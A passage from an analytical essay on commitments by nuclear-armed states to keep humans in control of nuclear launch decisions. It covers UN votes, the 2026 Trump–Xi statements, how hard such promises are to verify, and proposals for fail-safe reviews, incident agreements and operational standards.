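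The US delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The reversal followed a change of president and probably had little to do with nuclear procedures.

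Other governments also had doubts about Mexico's text. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address the specific difficulties of ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, and could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of war. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

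The vote is therefore better evidence of how governments feel about UN scrutiny of their arsenals than of how they feel about automated launches.

### The talks of 2026

The NPT Review Conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports. A final document requires consensus, so the conference produced no agreed text on AI. In early December, 75 states at a review conference of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under full human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

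The United States and China made more progress with each other. During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment* adds that, according to China, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

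On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency gave a vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

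Bessent's version is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence because it also covers conventional war. But it is looser, because a person can be "involved" in a machine's decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not define a major military action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. At best, it shows that both leaders were willing to be associated with the principle.

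Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

Russia's position is unclear. The Arms Control Association counts it among the five NPT nuclear powers that have affirmed human control in some form. But Russia voted against the resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and it has the only known dead-hand system.

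India has been clearer. On 19 October 2026 its representative, Manish Tewari, told the UN's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that India supports the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India had abstained on Mexico's resolution ten months earlier, which is further evidence that votes on that text were a poor test of governments' views on launch decisions.

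Pakistan also abstained, and it is not publicly known to have made an equally clear promise. North Korea voted no, which is consistent with its law on "automatic" retaliation. Israel also voted no, but it has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly have promised to keep people in control of them.

### What the promises cover

The texts differ mainly in how far back from the launch decision they reach.

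| Text | What stays in human hands | Does it reach warning and advice? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Partly, through "informing" | Joint political statement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the President's decisions | Partly, through "informing" | National policy that a later review can replace |
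| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Matching summaries of a meeting |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Control and oversight of the whole command system | Yes | Non-binding, without the support of any nuclear-armed state |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | National statement |
| Trump–Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Involvement in military decisions; no autonomy for major actions | Unclear | Spoken account only |

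The word "informing" in the 2022 texts could be read broadly enough to cover software that filters satellite data, which plainly helps to inform the President. McGuire reads the sentence much more narrowly, as concerning the decision to use the weapons. He told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate it as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong", because early warning and detection will benefit greatly from AI. Strategic Command seems to share this reading. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing and interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

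On this narrow reading, the United States could automate almost everything the President sees and still keep its promise. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they need AI to keep up. Her objection is stronger than any complaint about the promises' legal status, because a binding treaty with the Biden–Xi wording would have the same gap.

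Russia could promise human control of nuclear launches and still keep Perimeter, the retaliatory system known as "Dead Hand". As long as a few officers in Perimeter's bunker take the last step, Russia could truthfully say that a human controls the decision to launch.

### Record, restraint or talk

These promises may reflect a decision governments had already made, or they may keep governments from automating when they otherwise would have. They may also neither reflect nor affect what governments do.

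The American evidence mostly suggests that the choice to keep human control came before the promises. Pentagon officials already saw no reason to automate the decision when they were first asked to rule it out, and the three Western allies called human control long-standing policy. No public evidence suggests that any of them gave up a system it wanted. China's case is less certain, though Xi probably gave up little, since the Communist Party already keeps tight control of the weapons. But McGuire notes that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy, so the sentence is a little more informative from China than from the United States.

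There is no public record of a government cancelling a project or changing a procedure because it had promised human control, so researchers cannot show that such a promise restrained one. Promises could plausibly have a weaker effect. An American officer who wanted a dead hand would now have to argue against a published policy, and in 2025 Strategic Command repeated the commitment to keep a person in the loop, under a different administration from the one that wrote it. The commitment might matter most in a future dispute inside a government, where outsiders would not see its effect.

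The promises seem to be honest statements of what most of these governments already intended, but weak protection if their intentions change. The omission from the 2023 declaration, the UN votes and the lack of a written text in Shenzhen support the view that the promises are empty, and they show that governments avoid anything that might bind them. Still, no state is known to have broken its promise on launch decisions, although a breach would probably stay secret.

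A state's description of its nuclear command and control can still be useful to a rival. In the assurance game, a state that already plans to show restraint gains by convincing its rival of this, but the rival cannot check whether it is true.

### Why nobody can inspect a promise about software

Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. Arms inspectors can count missile silos, which are large and take years to build, but software is invisible from outside and an engineer can change it in minutes. The same computers, radios and missiles could serve a manual system or an automatic one, and the difference between the two may be small. Under the Pentagon's 2026 request for space-threat software, for example, the same product must work with or without an analyst's approval. An inspector who saw it running with an analyst would learn little about whether it would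 later run without one.

A state that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch has to prove that it has no automated launch system anywhere in its forces. This is even harder than proving that one exists, as a state making an automated threat must do. Inspectors could watch missile crews turn their keys in an exercise, but this wouldn't rule out a system like Perimeter, whose command rockets can launch missiles without any action by the crews. The evidence that would reassure a rival, such as code, network diagrams and crisis procedures, is also what the rival would need to attack the system.

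Horowitz warns that sharing information about AI safety could help an opponent make its military AI more reliable and so more effective. He expects the United States to be especially cautious about sharing it with China. He thinks the easiest measures to agree on would resemble the permissive action link, which makes a weapon safer without making it more powerful, but he admits it is unclear what the AI version would be.

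States that feel insecure may refuse to sign a promise of human control. Horowitz argues that the advantages of an automatic trigger may outweigh the risks for a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders at machine speed. The states that sign would then be those least likely to automate their launch decisions anyway.

The game suggests why an American promise to keep people in charge of missile launches would not win over a state like North Korea. Such a state mainly fears a fast conventional attack on its leadership rather than an automated American launch, and the promise would not address that fear. A promise not to attack command systems would come closer to what it needs. The agreement that India and Pakistan signed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a partial precedent, though it covers reactors and fuel plants rather than command posts. South Korea,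 however, would be very reluctant to give up its threat to strike the North's leadership.

### Reviews, incident rules and standards

A state can reduce some of these risks without trusting its rivals. Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. Williams argues that AI may make all three assumptions false.

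A review can cover everything the promises leave out, including commercial language models in intelligence offices, without requiring a treaty or revealing anything to an enemy. In the game, a review that convinced a government that accidents would reduce its payoff by 4 instead of 3 would lower the confidence it needs in its rival from 50% to 25%. But reviewers depend on the organisations they examine, and Sagan's research suggests that these organisations will play down their mistakes. Reviewers might also conclude that automation is safer than leaders had feared. Because a rival would see little of the result, reviews do more to prevent accidents than to reassure the rival.

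Horowitz's proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement requires cooperation. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set up notification procedures between the American and Soviet navies and, in his view, mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. States would share information about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other when one malfunctioned. For example, if a software fault caused a Chinese drone to ram an American ship, China could tell the United States before anyone retaliated.

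The American navy would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the ramming could also blame the software, and it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime. The message must also reach the officers who would have to react. In 1995 Russia received notice of the Norwegian research rocket, but the notice did not reach its radar crews. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is a start, and its value will depend on whether it connects to those officers.

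Operational standards would address the gap in the promises most directly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into practical safeguards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

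Neither specifies a standard for missile warning. A standard could require that officers see the satellite and radar reports separately before software merges them. It could also require the neutral display wording that Horowitz and colleagues recommend and the disclosure of generative AI that Shanahan wants. These rules, unlike "human control", are specific enough for a commander to know whether the staff have followed them.

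Commanders could also test whether the person in the loop catches false alarms. They could plant false alarms in exercises, without warning the officers on duty, and count how many the officers reject. If officers approved 19 out of 20, their presence would satisfy every promise in the table but prevent very few errors. The exercises would also have to simulate genuine attacks, or officers would learn to reject every alarm. Two rivals could agree on how to run such tests while each keeps its own results secret.
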